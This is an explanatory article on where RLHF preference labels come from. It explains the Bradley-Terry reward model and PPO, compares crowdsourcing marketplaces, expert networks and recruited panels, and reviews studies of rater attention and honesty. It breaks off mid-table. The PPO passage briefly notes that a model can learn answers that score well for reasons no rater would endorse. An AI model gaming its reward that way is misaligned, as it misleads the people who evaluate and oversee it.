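# Where the human feedback for RLHF comes from: crowdsourcing marketplaces, expert networks and recruited panels compared

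## What preference data is and the three ways of buying it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise directly. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, though, and RLHF turns many thousands of such choices into a numerical score that stands in for the missing formula. Each choice is a preference label, and the people who make the choices for pay are raters. (Papers and companies also use the words labeller, annotator and crowdworker.)

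Developers rarely have enough staff to do this work themselves, so they buy it from three kinds of supplier. On crowdsourcing marketplaces, anyone admitted to the site can take small paid tasks. Expert networks are companies that recruit and manage raters chosen for skill or credentials. Recruited panels are standing pools of people whose identities have been checked, from which a buyer draws a sample.

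### From one choice to a tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose the model produces answer A, five concrete steps, and answer B, five paragraphs of general encouragement. A rater reads both and picks A, and the label records the prompt, the winner and the loser.

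The person with the career trouble does not rate the answers. OpenAI's raters had to guess what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could guess wrong. The chosen answer may also be a bad one, since, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is only better than the alternatives shown. A model can still learn from a comparison in which both answers are wrong.

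Developers collect the choices in different ways. OpenAI showed raters between four and nine answers and had them rank them all, since a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early work, in which raters conversed with the model and chose between two replies at every turn. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Raters could also mark how strong their preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, whether the preference was moderate or strong.

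The labels then go to a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number instead of text. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a reward, r. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

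The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5.

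Training compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty for each label, known as the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two rewards. If the rater picked B, the loss is about 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. In this example, a label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore has almost three times the effect of one that confirms it, even if the rater clicked the wrong answer by mistake.

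Bai and colleagues checked the accuracy of these probabilities against choices that the model had not seen in training. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the predictions matched the raters' choices very closely. With harmlessness data mixed in, the model was slightly under-confident, meaning that raters chose the response it scored higher somewhat more often than it predicted.

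The last stage of training needs no new human labels, and OpenAI ran it on 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because a model that strays too far can learn to give answers that score well for reasons no rater would endorse. Through these scores, whatever the reward model learned from the raters, including any bad habits, shapes answers to prompts the raters never saw.

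OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT from GPT-3, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Some newer methods have fewer steps. Direct Preference Optimization skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the raters' choices, but it needs the same labels (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*).

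### Who admits, assigns, pays and sees

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was the best-known crowdsourcing marketplace for most of RLHF's history. It opened in 2005 and at its peak reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

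A buyer on MTurk split a job into small tasks, set a reward for each and posted them. Workers browsed the list and chose which tasks to do. The buyer could restrict a task to workers with certain qualifications, such as a location or a good record on the buyer's earlier tasks, and could have several workers do the same task to compare their answers. The buyer had 30 days to approve or reject the work, without Amazon's involvement, after which it was approved automatically. Buyers knew workers by an ID, though the University of Florida's *Use of Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) for Social/Behavioral Research Projects* warned researchers that Amazon did not intend the site to support anonymity.

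An expert network sells finished data, and the buyer may never deal with the raters. Professionals create profiles on Mercor, one of the larger networks, which matches them to contracts and pays them weekly. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors on a given day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Lambert describes buying this data as closer to procurement than to posting a task. The buyer and vendor agree on a long instruction document that covers many corner cases, and the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Buyers have to book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead. How much the buyer learns about individual raters depends on the contract.

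Prolific is the main example of a recruited panel. Its customers were originally academics who needed study participants, and using it still resembles recruiting for a study. Prolific has a third party check each participant's identity. The buyer describes who they want, eligible participants sign up, and the buyer approves each submission. According to Prolific's *Participants' personal data*, the buyer sees basic demographic information, answers to any screening questions and the participant's history on the site, all under a pseudonymous ID. The buyer needs Prolific's written approval to ask for a name or an email address.

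| Source | Who admits the rater | Who assigns and pays for the work | What the buyer can see of the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing marketplace (MTurk, until 2026) | The site; buyers can add conditions for a task | The rater picks the task; the buyer sets the reward and approves payment | A worker ID, chosen qualifications, work done for that buyer |
| Expert network (Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI's Outlier) | The company, after screening for skill or credentials | The company, under a contract with the buyer | Whatever the contract provides for |
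| Recruited panel (Prolific) | The panel, after an identity check | The buyer defines the sample and funds the study; eligible participants sign up | Demographics, screening answers and history, under a pseudonymous ID |

Real purchases often fit more than one of these rows. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with MTurk, but soon settled on a hand-picked group of its workers and kept in touch with them through a shared chat channel. The result was a small managed workforce paid through a marketplace. Prolific has become more like the expert networks. Prolific's *The right expertise, when your project needs it* advertises more than 20,000 healthcare professionals, with licences checked against official registries, and *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you* offers preference data from experts whom the company recruits and trains for the buyer.

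Scale AI is even harder to classify. It supplied some of the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, whom OpenAI chose for their sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, not for specialist knowledge. Its current platform, Outlier, advertises for people with deep knowledge, but Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* states that some projects require no degree. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* announced a "Marketplace" that gives contributors more say over which projects they take.

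A company's name is therefore a poor guide to what a buyer got. Most published comparisons of platforms test the workers a buyer gets by default, so their scores are weak evidence about selected groups such as Anthropic's shortlist of MTurk workers or the doctors on Prolific.

### Four faults that go by the name of low quality

Buyers and vendors use label "quality" to refer to at least four different real or apparent problems.

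The first problem is inattention. Lambert describes a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A rater who skims may choose the prettier poem and miss that it breaks the rule, which rereading the prompt would have revealed. Bai and colleagues observed a similar fault. Their raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, though one click would have exposed the fabrication. But Anthropic had not expected its raters to do much fact-checking, so the task's design was partly to blame.

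Lack of knowledge looks similar in the data but has a different cause. In one test item, written by hand at Anthropic, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply is an apology for not knowing. The other is fluent and detailed, but it gives the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the true figures are 538 and 270. Anthropic's reward models gave the fluent reply a much higher score. Bai and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had trained the models only on machine-written text. But a human rater who does not know the figures could read both replies carefully and make the same choice.

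A dishonest rater submits judgements that are not his or her own. In the simplest case, the rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice. Prolific treats this as a separate threat from automated bots, since the participant is a real person who has passed the identity check. In other cases, someone other than the person the company admitted does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a trade in Outlier accounts opened with European phone numbers and identity papers. Labels from either source may well be correct, but the buyer paid for one person's judgement and received another person's or a machine's.

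Raters can also disagree because their opinions differ, even when they have read the replies, know the subject and answer honestly. For example, when a user asks how to pick a lock, one rater may prefer the reply with clear instructions because lockpicking is a legal hobby in many places. Another may prefer the cautious reply, and it isn't clear that either rater is wrong.

Coyne argues that how a developer should treat disagreement among raters depends on what it hired them to do. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to cases that its staff have no time for. Then a rater who departs from the developer's view has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule it. Raters may instead supply evidence, either about a fact, where expertise counts and agreement is a good sign, or about public opinion, where disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. Or they may have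 some authority of their own as representatives of the public, in which case weeding out dissenters defeats the purpose. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first group, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Anthropic's early work in the second, since Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The argument seems right, and it implies, uncomfortably for buyers, that whoever wrote an unclear instruction is at fault when raters disagree over how to apply it. For example, an instruction to favour answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless does not tell raters whose idea of harm to use, so some will try to guess company policy while others follow their own conscience.

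The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish between the reasons for raters' choices. If 27 raters in 100 choose answer B, the formula fits a reward difference of about 1, whether those 27 were skimming, misinformed, copying from a chatbot or actually preferred B. Skimming, misinformation and copying need different remedies. A question that catches skimmers will not catch a careful rater who has the election figures wrong, and a licensed doctor may still skim when tired.

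### What else developers buy, and how little is public

Preference labels are only part of the human data sold in 2026. The two other main uses Lambert names are writing training prompts and devising tasks at the limit of what models can do. A computer can check the answers to some of these tasks. In mathematics, for instance, a correct solution and an incorrect one make a preference pair without a rater, so the expert's work is to write the problem and its answer. Where no such check exists, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade each answer. Office Hours' *Expert Data Services* offers physicians to write rubrics and rank pairs of answers. Prolific's coders also evaluate coding agents and produce step-by-step records of coding work.

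Very little of the commercial data is public. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons in 2022, and NVIDIA has published the largest recent sets, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. But according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One reason is that default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the data.

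## How raters are recruited, screened and trained

Before raters produce any preference labels, the supplier usually decides whom to admit, and the buyer then decides which of those people to keep.

The best accounts of how developers screen their raters concern models that are several generations old. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the published documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, one of which was how the developer hired and prepared its raters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave fairly detailed answers in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards add nothing, and those for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contain nothing on the subject. Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the omission, including commercial secrecy and the growing use of AI-generated feedback in place of human labels.

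### What each supplier checks

MTurk left most of the filtering to buyers. A buyer could require a minimum approval rating, which was the share of a worker's past submissions that had been approved. The rating was a rough guide at best. MTurk eventually approved unreviewed work automatically, so a worker could build up a high rating from buyers who never checked the work. The rating also covered every kind of task, so thousands of approved image tags didn't show that a worker could choose well between two essays.

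Amazon also awarded a "Masters" qualification to workers whose overall record it judged to be strong. Anthropic recruited only US-based workers who held it. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had also tried MTurk's general and international workers, and thought the data from them was considerably worse. They relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to the qualification or to location.

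Expert networks test mainly for knowledge. Applicants typically submit proof of their credentials, have an interview (conducted by an AI system at Mercor) and complete trial tasks. These checks address lack of knowledge, only one of the four faults that buyers call low quality. Developers may know little about how the companies they buy from choose raters. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which Chalkidis quotes, "several data work platforms" are responsible for engaging and managing its workers.

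Participants on Prolific, a recruited panel, pass an identity check and then answer profile questions on matters such as age, nationality and first language. Buyers use the answers to decide who may see a study. They can also set quotas, which fix the number of places for a group. For example, in a study of 300 adults from a country where 51% of adults are women, the panel would offer 153 places to women and close them once they were full. Quotas don't test whether participants are good at comparing answers.

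### How buyers chose among the people on offer

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters through Scale AI and through Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers individually. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test in four parts:

| Part of the test | What the candidate did | How OpenAI judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Marked prompts and answers likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text | Agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a cut-off of about 75% |
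| Ranking | Put several answers to a user's prompt in order of overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings, with a cut-off of about 75% |
| Writing | Wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed careful handling | The researchers' ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, with a cut-off of about 6 |
| Self-assessment | Listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | The researchers' judgement |

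The cut-offs were soft, and OpenAI made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results. It wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive speech about many different groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire people by demographic traits, so it asked candidates to assess their own knowledge instead. Candidates may overestimate their ability to spot insults, and the test did not check their claims group by group.

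Meta used a similar mixture for Llama 2 in 2023. According to Chalkidis, candidates took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, answered questions on sensitive topics, graded existing answers and wrote new ones. However, Meta described these tests when discussing people who write model answers for training, and did not specify in its report whether the raters who supplied its 1.4 million preference comparisons also took them.

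OpenAI had relied more on a trial period for an earlier project. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references, and its raters had to judge whether the references supported the answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that prospective raters did a few hours of paid work, which the researchers checked by hand. Most of those hired had at least an undergraduate degree. A trial lets the buyer see the candidate do the job, which a credential or an interview does not. But it also takes up researchers' time, which is probably why it suits a team of dozens better than one of thousands.

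Anthropic screened its workers after they had started. It first let Masters-qualified MTurk workers talk to its models. Bai and colleagues then read the conversations of the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They did not check whether the workers had picked the right answers. They conjectured that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also tend to be better judges of a reply, and writing was much easier to assess. They vetted a further group from Upwork in the same light way, and banned a small number of MTurk workers whose data was very poor.

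The conjecture is plausible, but the paper offers little support for it. The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' and described the agreement as poor. Choosing raters who wrote well had therefore not produced a group that judged as the researchers did, although the raters did not necessarily judge badly.

### A few people supply most of the labels

The number of people on a project can overstate how many opinions went into it. OpenAI began WebGPT with ten Upwork contractors, who eventually supplied about 25% of the data, and then added 46 more through Surge AI, who supplied about 75%. Across both groups, the five most productive contractors supplied around half of the data.

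Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, which took about ten minutes each. If the top five raters also did half of these, each made over 2,000, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work. A habit of any one of these raters, such as favoring long answers, would have affected about a tenth of the labels.

Anthropic settled on about 30 selected workers for its high-priority tasks, around half from Upwork and half from MTurk. In a typical week, the MTurk workers produced 80–85% of this group's comparisons. Bai and colleagues explain that the MTurk workers opted in to more tasks and had a reason to finish conversations quickly because they were paid by the task. The Upwork contractors were paid by the hour, and the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations from them. The pay structure therefore gave more weight to the MTurk workers' judgements, though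 nobody had decided that those judgements were better.

OpenAI kept its InstructGPT rating team small so that researchers could talk to people who were doing the task full-time. But to save money, it also had only one rater label most of the comparisons, so there was no second label to offset that rater's quirks or reveal that an item was contentious.

### Training changes what a label means

Once hired, raters learn what the developer wants. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters went through an onboarding process, received detailed written instructions for each task and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI rewrote the instructions several times, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent.

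As part of the rewriting, OpenAI changed what raters were told to prioritise, from helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a user asks for something risky, and one answer explains how to do it while the other declines, a conscientious rater could correctly choose the explanation when labelling training data and the refusal in the final evaluations. She need not have changed her mind, so it would be a mistake to read either label as her personal preference.

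Instructions to raters can also affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible, because raters may have favoured hedged answers and the reward model may have learned that preference.

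WebGPT's raters learned a more elaborate procedure from a video and a long document. They first judged whether the question made sense. For each answer, they rated how trustworthy its references were and marked how well the evidence supported each claim. Then they compared the two answers on several qualities, such as coherence, before giving an overall verdict. They did not have to research the facts independently. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

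OpenAI trained the reward model only on the overall verdict. The other steps may still have been useful because they make a rater read closely, but for most of the project raters had to complete them only 10% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues worried that the detailed criteria they taught their raters might not match those of ordinary users. To compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they therefore hired new contractors who had never seen the full instructions and gave them a much shorter set. These contractors preferred the best WebGPT model's answers 69% of the time. For other comparisons, Nakano and colleagues still trusted their trained raters more, because it is harder to know why someone chose an answer when they had minimal instructions. Both concerns seem reasonable, since training makes labels easier to interpret but also makes raters less like the people who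 will use the product.

Anthropic left its raters more freedom, but it explained the task in a pop-up and gave longer advice with examples on a linked page. On that page, which Bai and colleagues reproduce in part, Anthropic asked raters to fact-check claims and warned them that the model often invented web addresses. The raters still favoured replies with dead links, so putting a rule on a separate page is evidently not enough to make people follow it, particularly when their pay depends on how many tasks they finish.

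The selected workers also received suggestions through their chat channel. One was to test the model's honesty with nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. Anthropic's raters wrote the prompts as well as judging the replies, so such advice influenced the model's training data.

### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

Two of the four parts of OpenAI's test rewarded candidates for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers. This is a sensible way to find careful people when a question has a right answer, but when the question is a matter of taste, it selects people who share the researchers' preferences.

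Screening can favour candidates who share the researchers' preferences over more careful ones, as a hypothetical ranking test of 100 comparisons shows. In 70 of them one answer is plainly better, and the other 30 depend on whether the rater prefers cautious or direct answers. The researchers prefer cautious ones. A careful candidate who prefers direct answers agrees with them only on the 70 clear cases and scores 70%. A careless candidate who prefers cautious answers makes 20 mistakes and scores 80%. With a cut-off of 75%, only the careless candidate is hired.

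The reward model then learns only from the candidates who passed. If all the candidates were evenly split on the 30 matters of taste, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to everyone's labels would give a reward difference of about zero, which correctly reflects the split. If nine in ten of those who passed prefer caution, the fitted difference becomes ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The researchers' own preference now looks like a strong preference among independent raters. Testing the finished model on the same raters would not expose the problem, because they would favor the answers they had trained it to give.

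It is difficult to say how far this happened with InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues provide two pieces of evidence that it was not severe. The second group of raters, who came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test, favoured InstructGPT about as often as the first group did, and agreed with one another slightly more often. The researchers also divided their screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

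InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 was so large, though, that people with quite different tastes could have agreed about it. A fairer test would use pairs of good answers that differ mainly in style or caution. The experiment with five groups shows only that the reward models had not memorised the habits of a few individuals. It cannot detect a taste that all five groups shared, since everyone in it had passed the same screening test.

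A developer who keeps only the raters with high agreement scores might well dismiss those who ask the hardest questions. At one stage, Anthropic's raters reviewed each other's choices, and Bai and colleagues noticed that raters who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. As the conversations became more sophisticated, it became harder to say which reply was better.

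Selecting and training raters to think as the developer does is acceptable if the developer wants them to extend its own judgement, which is how Coyne reads InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues were open about this and did not claim that they or their raters were the right people to supply a model's preferences. The practice becomes a problem when the developer then presents the raters' choices as what people in general want. Chalkidis makes a related complaint, that developers tend to treat raters as the source of a model's values when guidelines and onboarding have already heavily shaped the raters' behaviour.

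### Who the raters were

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent their raters anonymous surveys. The results show how much two "human" datasets can differ:

| | InstructGPT raters | Anthropic, selected workers | Anthropic, general workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
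| Undergraduate degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |

These groups are so small that one or two people can change a percentage considerably. Of the InstructGPT respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American, with each 22% representing about four people. Anthropic's MTurk workers were all in the United States. In both teams, few of those who did the most important work were older or lacked a degree. Anthropic's selected workers were younger than its general pool, although it had chosen them for their writing, not their age.

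Language narrowed the InstructGPT group further. More than 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, but some raters used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

### Samples built to represent a population

Researchers outside these product teams have instead tried to recruit raters who represent a population. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries through Prolific, including samples meant to match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they wanted a model to behave. A pseudonymous ID links each of their later ratings to their survey answers.

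Researchers can use the profiles to answer questions that InstructGPT's data could not, such as whether older and younger participants prefer different replies, or whether people choose the behaviour they said they wanted. PRISM was designed to measure differences between people, and it concentrated on value-laden and culturally controversial subjects, where disagreement is most likely. OpenAI, by contrast, had screened for people who would handle such subjects the way its researchers did.

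PRISM's national samples are representative only in age, gender and ethnicity, so they could still contain too many graduates. PRISM also recruited only English speakers, which matters much more in some countries than in others.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) balances some of its samples on the same three traits, but it uses the word "representative" only for a separate survey that also matched people on education and region. Its preference dataset, Community Alignment, contains over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India, far more people than worked on the early commercial datasets whose staffing is public. Each person made about 65 comparisons on average, so a single rater's habits should matter far less than they did in WebGPT.

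All of these participants still completed a training phase and took attention tests, and human reviewers audited the reasons they gave for their choices. Whether such training reduces the variety of opinion presumably depends on its content. Explaining how the buttons work should be harmless, but telling people which kind of answer is better would bring back the circularity.

The same work found that varied raters are not enough. When the candidate answers came from ordinary repeated sampling of a model, none of the preference learning methods the researchers tested effectively steered a model towards a chosen value. This is probably because such answers are often very similar. If both replies to a question about family duty take the same individualist view, a rater who believes in deferring to one's parents cannot express that belief by choosing between them.

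*PLURAL* (2026) recruited no raters. It used answers that people had already given to a large international survey of values, selecting 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match that country's mix of sex, age and education. A language model turned each person's answers into prompts with a preferred and a rejected reply, which it then expanded into the style of a chatbot. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, or roughly 250 for each of the 2,000 people.

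The method is easy to extend, since the survey has more than 150,000 respondents, and it reaches people who would never sign up to a site for paid tasks. But those people never saw the replies. Someone who told an interviewer that religion is important in her life may or may not want a chatbot to bring it up when she asks about her divorce, and the label depends on a model's prediction. The researchers checked by hand that the generated replies were faithful to the survey answers, but they did not ask the respondents which replies they preferred. A sample of 100 people per country is also small once it is divided by two sexes and four age bands, which leaves an average of 12 or 13 people in each group.

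As of 2025, Chalkidis had found no sign that any of the major developers he surveyed had put such ideas into practice. The closest thing in their documents was Google's statement that it considered diversity of gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" on Gemini. Google did not say whether these included preference labelling.

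## Attention, comprehension and lying in tests across platforms

Raters can pass every screening test and still skim the answers or misreport what they did. Psychologists and economists who recruit study participants online have the same worry, and they have tested suppliers against one another more openly than AI developers have. Their participants filled in questionnaires instead of comparing chatbot answers, so only some of the results apply to preference labelling.

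### What the questionnaires measure

To compare platforms, researchers post the same questionnaire to several pools and include questions that show how participants are behaving. For *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) first asked 129 researchers which aspects of data quality mattered most to them when choosing where to recruit. Comprehension, attention and honesty came top, followed by reliability, meaning how consistent a person's answers are with one another.

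An attention check is a question whose right answer is obvious to anyone who reads it. Peer's team placed one under a long paragraph that looked like the usual introduction to an opinion survey. In it, they told participants to answer "two" to the next question and to add three to that number for the one after. Anyone who skipped straight to the questions, which were about jobs and family, would give a sincere opinion and fail.

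Attention checks can pass people who give incoherent answers and fail people who are paying attention. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) cites a study in which 15% of respondents gave incoherent answers, and about 2% of the whole sample gave such answers but still passed the checks. The paper also describes people who failed a check because they took it seriously. When the check stated that all their friends were aliens, some replied that everyone is an alien if there is life elsewhere.

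To test comprehension, Peer's team told participants that they would have 20 seconds to count the people in a picture. In a further paragraph, the team told them to ignore this and report zero, whatever they saw. Participants then had to explain the instructions in their own words. Coders marked the explanations without knowing which platform each came from. They were lenient, failing an answer only if two coders agreed that it was, for example, gibberish, a single word such as "nice" or a copy of the instructions.

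Researchers test reliability by asking about the same thing more than once. Douglas and his co-authors asked whether the government should invest in green energy, and asked again 21 questions later. Few people change their minds about energy policy in a couple of minutes, so a weak correlation between the two answers suggests careless clicking.

### How to measure lying

Peer and colleagues tested honesty with a task in which participants could earn more by lying and nobody seemed to be checking. Each participant saw five tables of 12 numbers, one at a time, and had 20 seconds per table to find the two numbers that added up to exactly 10, such as 4.81 and 5.19. Participants reported only whether they had found the pair, and each reported success earned a bonus of 10 US cents, or 10 pence on Prolific. The fifth table contained no such pair, so any claim to have solved it was false.

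The task measures some carelessness as well as dishonesty, because false claims are not always lies. Someone in a hurry could add 4.81 and 5.29 and believe that the total was 10, and a person clicking at random would often claim success without thinking about the bonus.

Other tests estimate how common lying is in a group without identifying who lied. Suppose 600 people each roll a die in private and earn a bonus for reporting a six. Chance should produce about 100 sixes, and a total above 120 would be very unusual. If 200 people report a six, then about 100 of the 500 who rolled something else lied, or 20%. Any one of the 200 may have rolled a real six, so the researcher cannot tell which of them lied. A buyer could use this method to choose between suppliers, but not to decide which raters to dismiss.

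*Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* describes an experiment in which Suri and colleagues inferred from group-level results that MTurk workers misreported rolls of virtual dice, even when little money was at stake. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* also relies on group-level inference, and reports that a substantially higher proportion of people cheated for profit on MTurk than on Prolific.

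Peer's team later tested for lying more directly. At the end of a second questionnaire, they offered a well-paid future study and set its age range so that each participant fell outside it, which meant that anyone who claimed to qualify would be lying. A programming error hid the age range from women, who therefore had no reason to think they were ineligible. Among men, who saw the question as intended, 42.5% on MTurk falsely claimed to qualify, compared with 7.1% on Prolific. The error shows that an unclear trap question can make honest raters look dishonest.

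### Results with and without filters

Peer's first study ran in September 2020 with about 500 US residents from each of five sources. Researchers could run their own studies on Prolific, on MTurk and on the MTurk Toolkit, an interface through which a company called CloudResearch recruited from the same MTurk workers. Qualtrics Panels and Dynata are suppliers that arrange the sample for the buyer. The team applied no quality filters to any source. Gordon (2021), a co-author who works for Prolific, summarised the results in an article of the same title on the company's website:

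| Source | Passed both attention checks | Explained the instructions correctly (average of two tasks) | Did not claim to have solved the unsolvable table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 69% | 81% | 84% |
| MTurk through CloudResearch | 51% | 45% | 54% |
| MTurk | 48% | 42% | 55% |
| Qualtrics Panels | 22% | 52% | 78% |
| Dynata | 22% | 51% | 69% |

Attention and honesty evidently do not always go together. Only 22% of the Qualtrics participants passed both attention checks, but they made far fewer false claims than MTurk workers. Their average age was 60, compared with 37 on MTurk, so they may have cared less about ten cents.

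The platforms rank differently again on how much participants adjust their answers to look good. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, participants from Qualtrics scored 3.4 on a scale of this tendency, while those from MTurk and Prolific scored about 2.7. Preference labelling may bring out this kind of dishonesty more than cheating for money. For example, a rater comparing two answers about immigration may pick the one a decent person is supposed to prefer.

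In their second study, Peer's team admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 95% and at least 100 earlier submissions. They also used a CloudResearch option that blocked workers with a record of poor data. They left out Qualtrics and Dynata because neither offered such filters. Comprehension was 87% on Prolific, 85% on CloudResearch and 59% on MTurk. At least 86% of participants on Prolific and on CloudResearch passed both attention checks, compared with 68% on MTurk. Honesty was 71% on Prolific, 69% on CloudResearch and 46% on MTurk. The honesty scores for Prolific and MTurk were lower than in the first study, probably because there were now two unsolvable tables, which gave participants two chances to make a false claim.

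CloudResearch probably improved on MTurk's results because it did its own blocking of poor workers. Its toolkit drew on MTurk's own workers, so the gap between 59% and 85% can hardly be due to a different kind of person signing up. Both samples also had to meet the same approval threshold.

The approval threshold seems to have done little, since Peer's team found that approval ratings did not predict data quality. One reason, according to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation across six online recruitment platforms*, is that university researchers are generally expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, however bad the answers. How people used the site was a better guide to quality. The worst data came from MTurk workers who said the site was their main source of income but spent only a few hours a week on it.

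### Who paid for the studies

Three of the five researchers on the Peer study worked for Prolific, which also funded it, according to *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (OConnell, Bautista and colleagues, 2025). In *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?*, which CloudResearch sponsored, Litman, Moss and colleagues objected that Peer's team had turned off CloudResearch's recommended filters, including some that were on by default. They repeated the study with those filters on and found that CloudResearch's data was better than Prolific's. Peer's team then added their second study, which used filters, and found the two companies' data about equally good.

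Both choices of settings are defensible, since turning the filters off shows what the unfiltered pool is like and leaving them on shows what a sensible buyer would get. Still, each company's researchers found their own employer's pool to be the best when they chose the settings, which is suspicious. They agreed only that MTurk without filters was poor, and this suited both companies because Prolific competed with MTurk and CloudResearch sold the filters for it.

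Douglas and his co-authors took no money from any of the platforms. They recruited about 500 people each from Prolific, CloudResearch, MTurk and Qualtrics, and compared them with 555 students at their own university who took part for course credit. Where a site allowed it, they required participants to have completed 100 earlier surveys and to have a 95% approval rating. The questionnaire included a short video about sustainability, and the median completion time ranged from about 9 to 13 minutes across the sources.

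| Source | Remembered which video they had seen | Correlation between answers to the repeated question | "High-quality" respondents | Cost per high-quality respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 83% | 0.87 | 68% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 82% | 0.87 | 62% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 75% | 0.88 | 53% | $8.17 |
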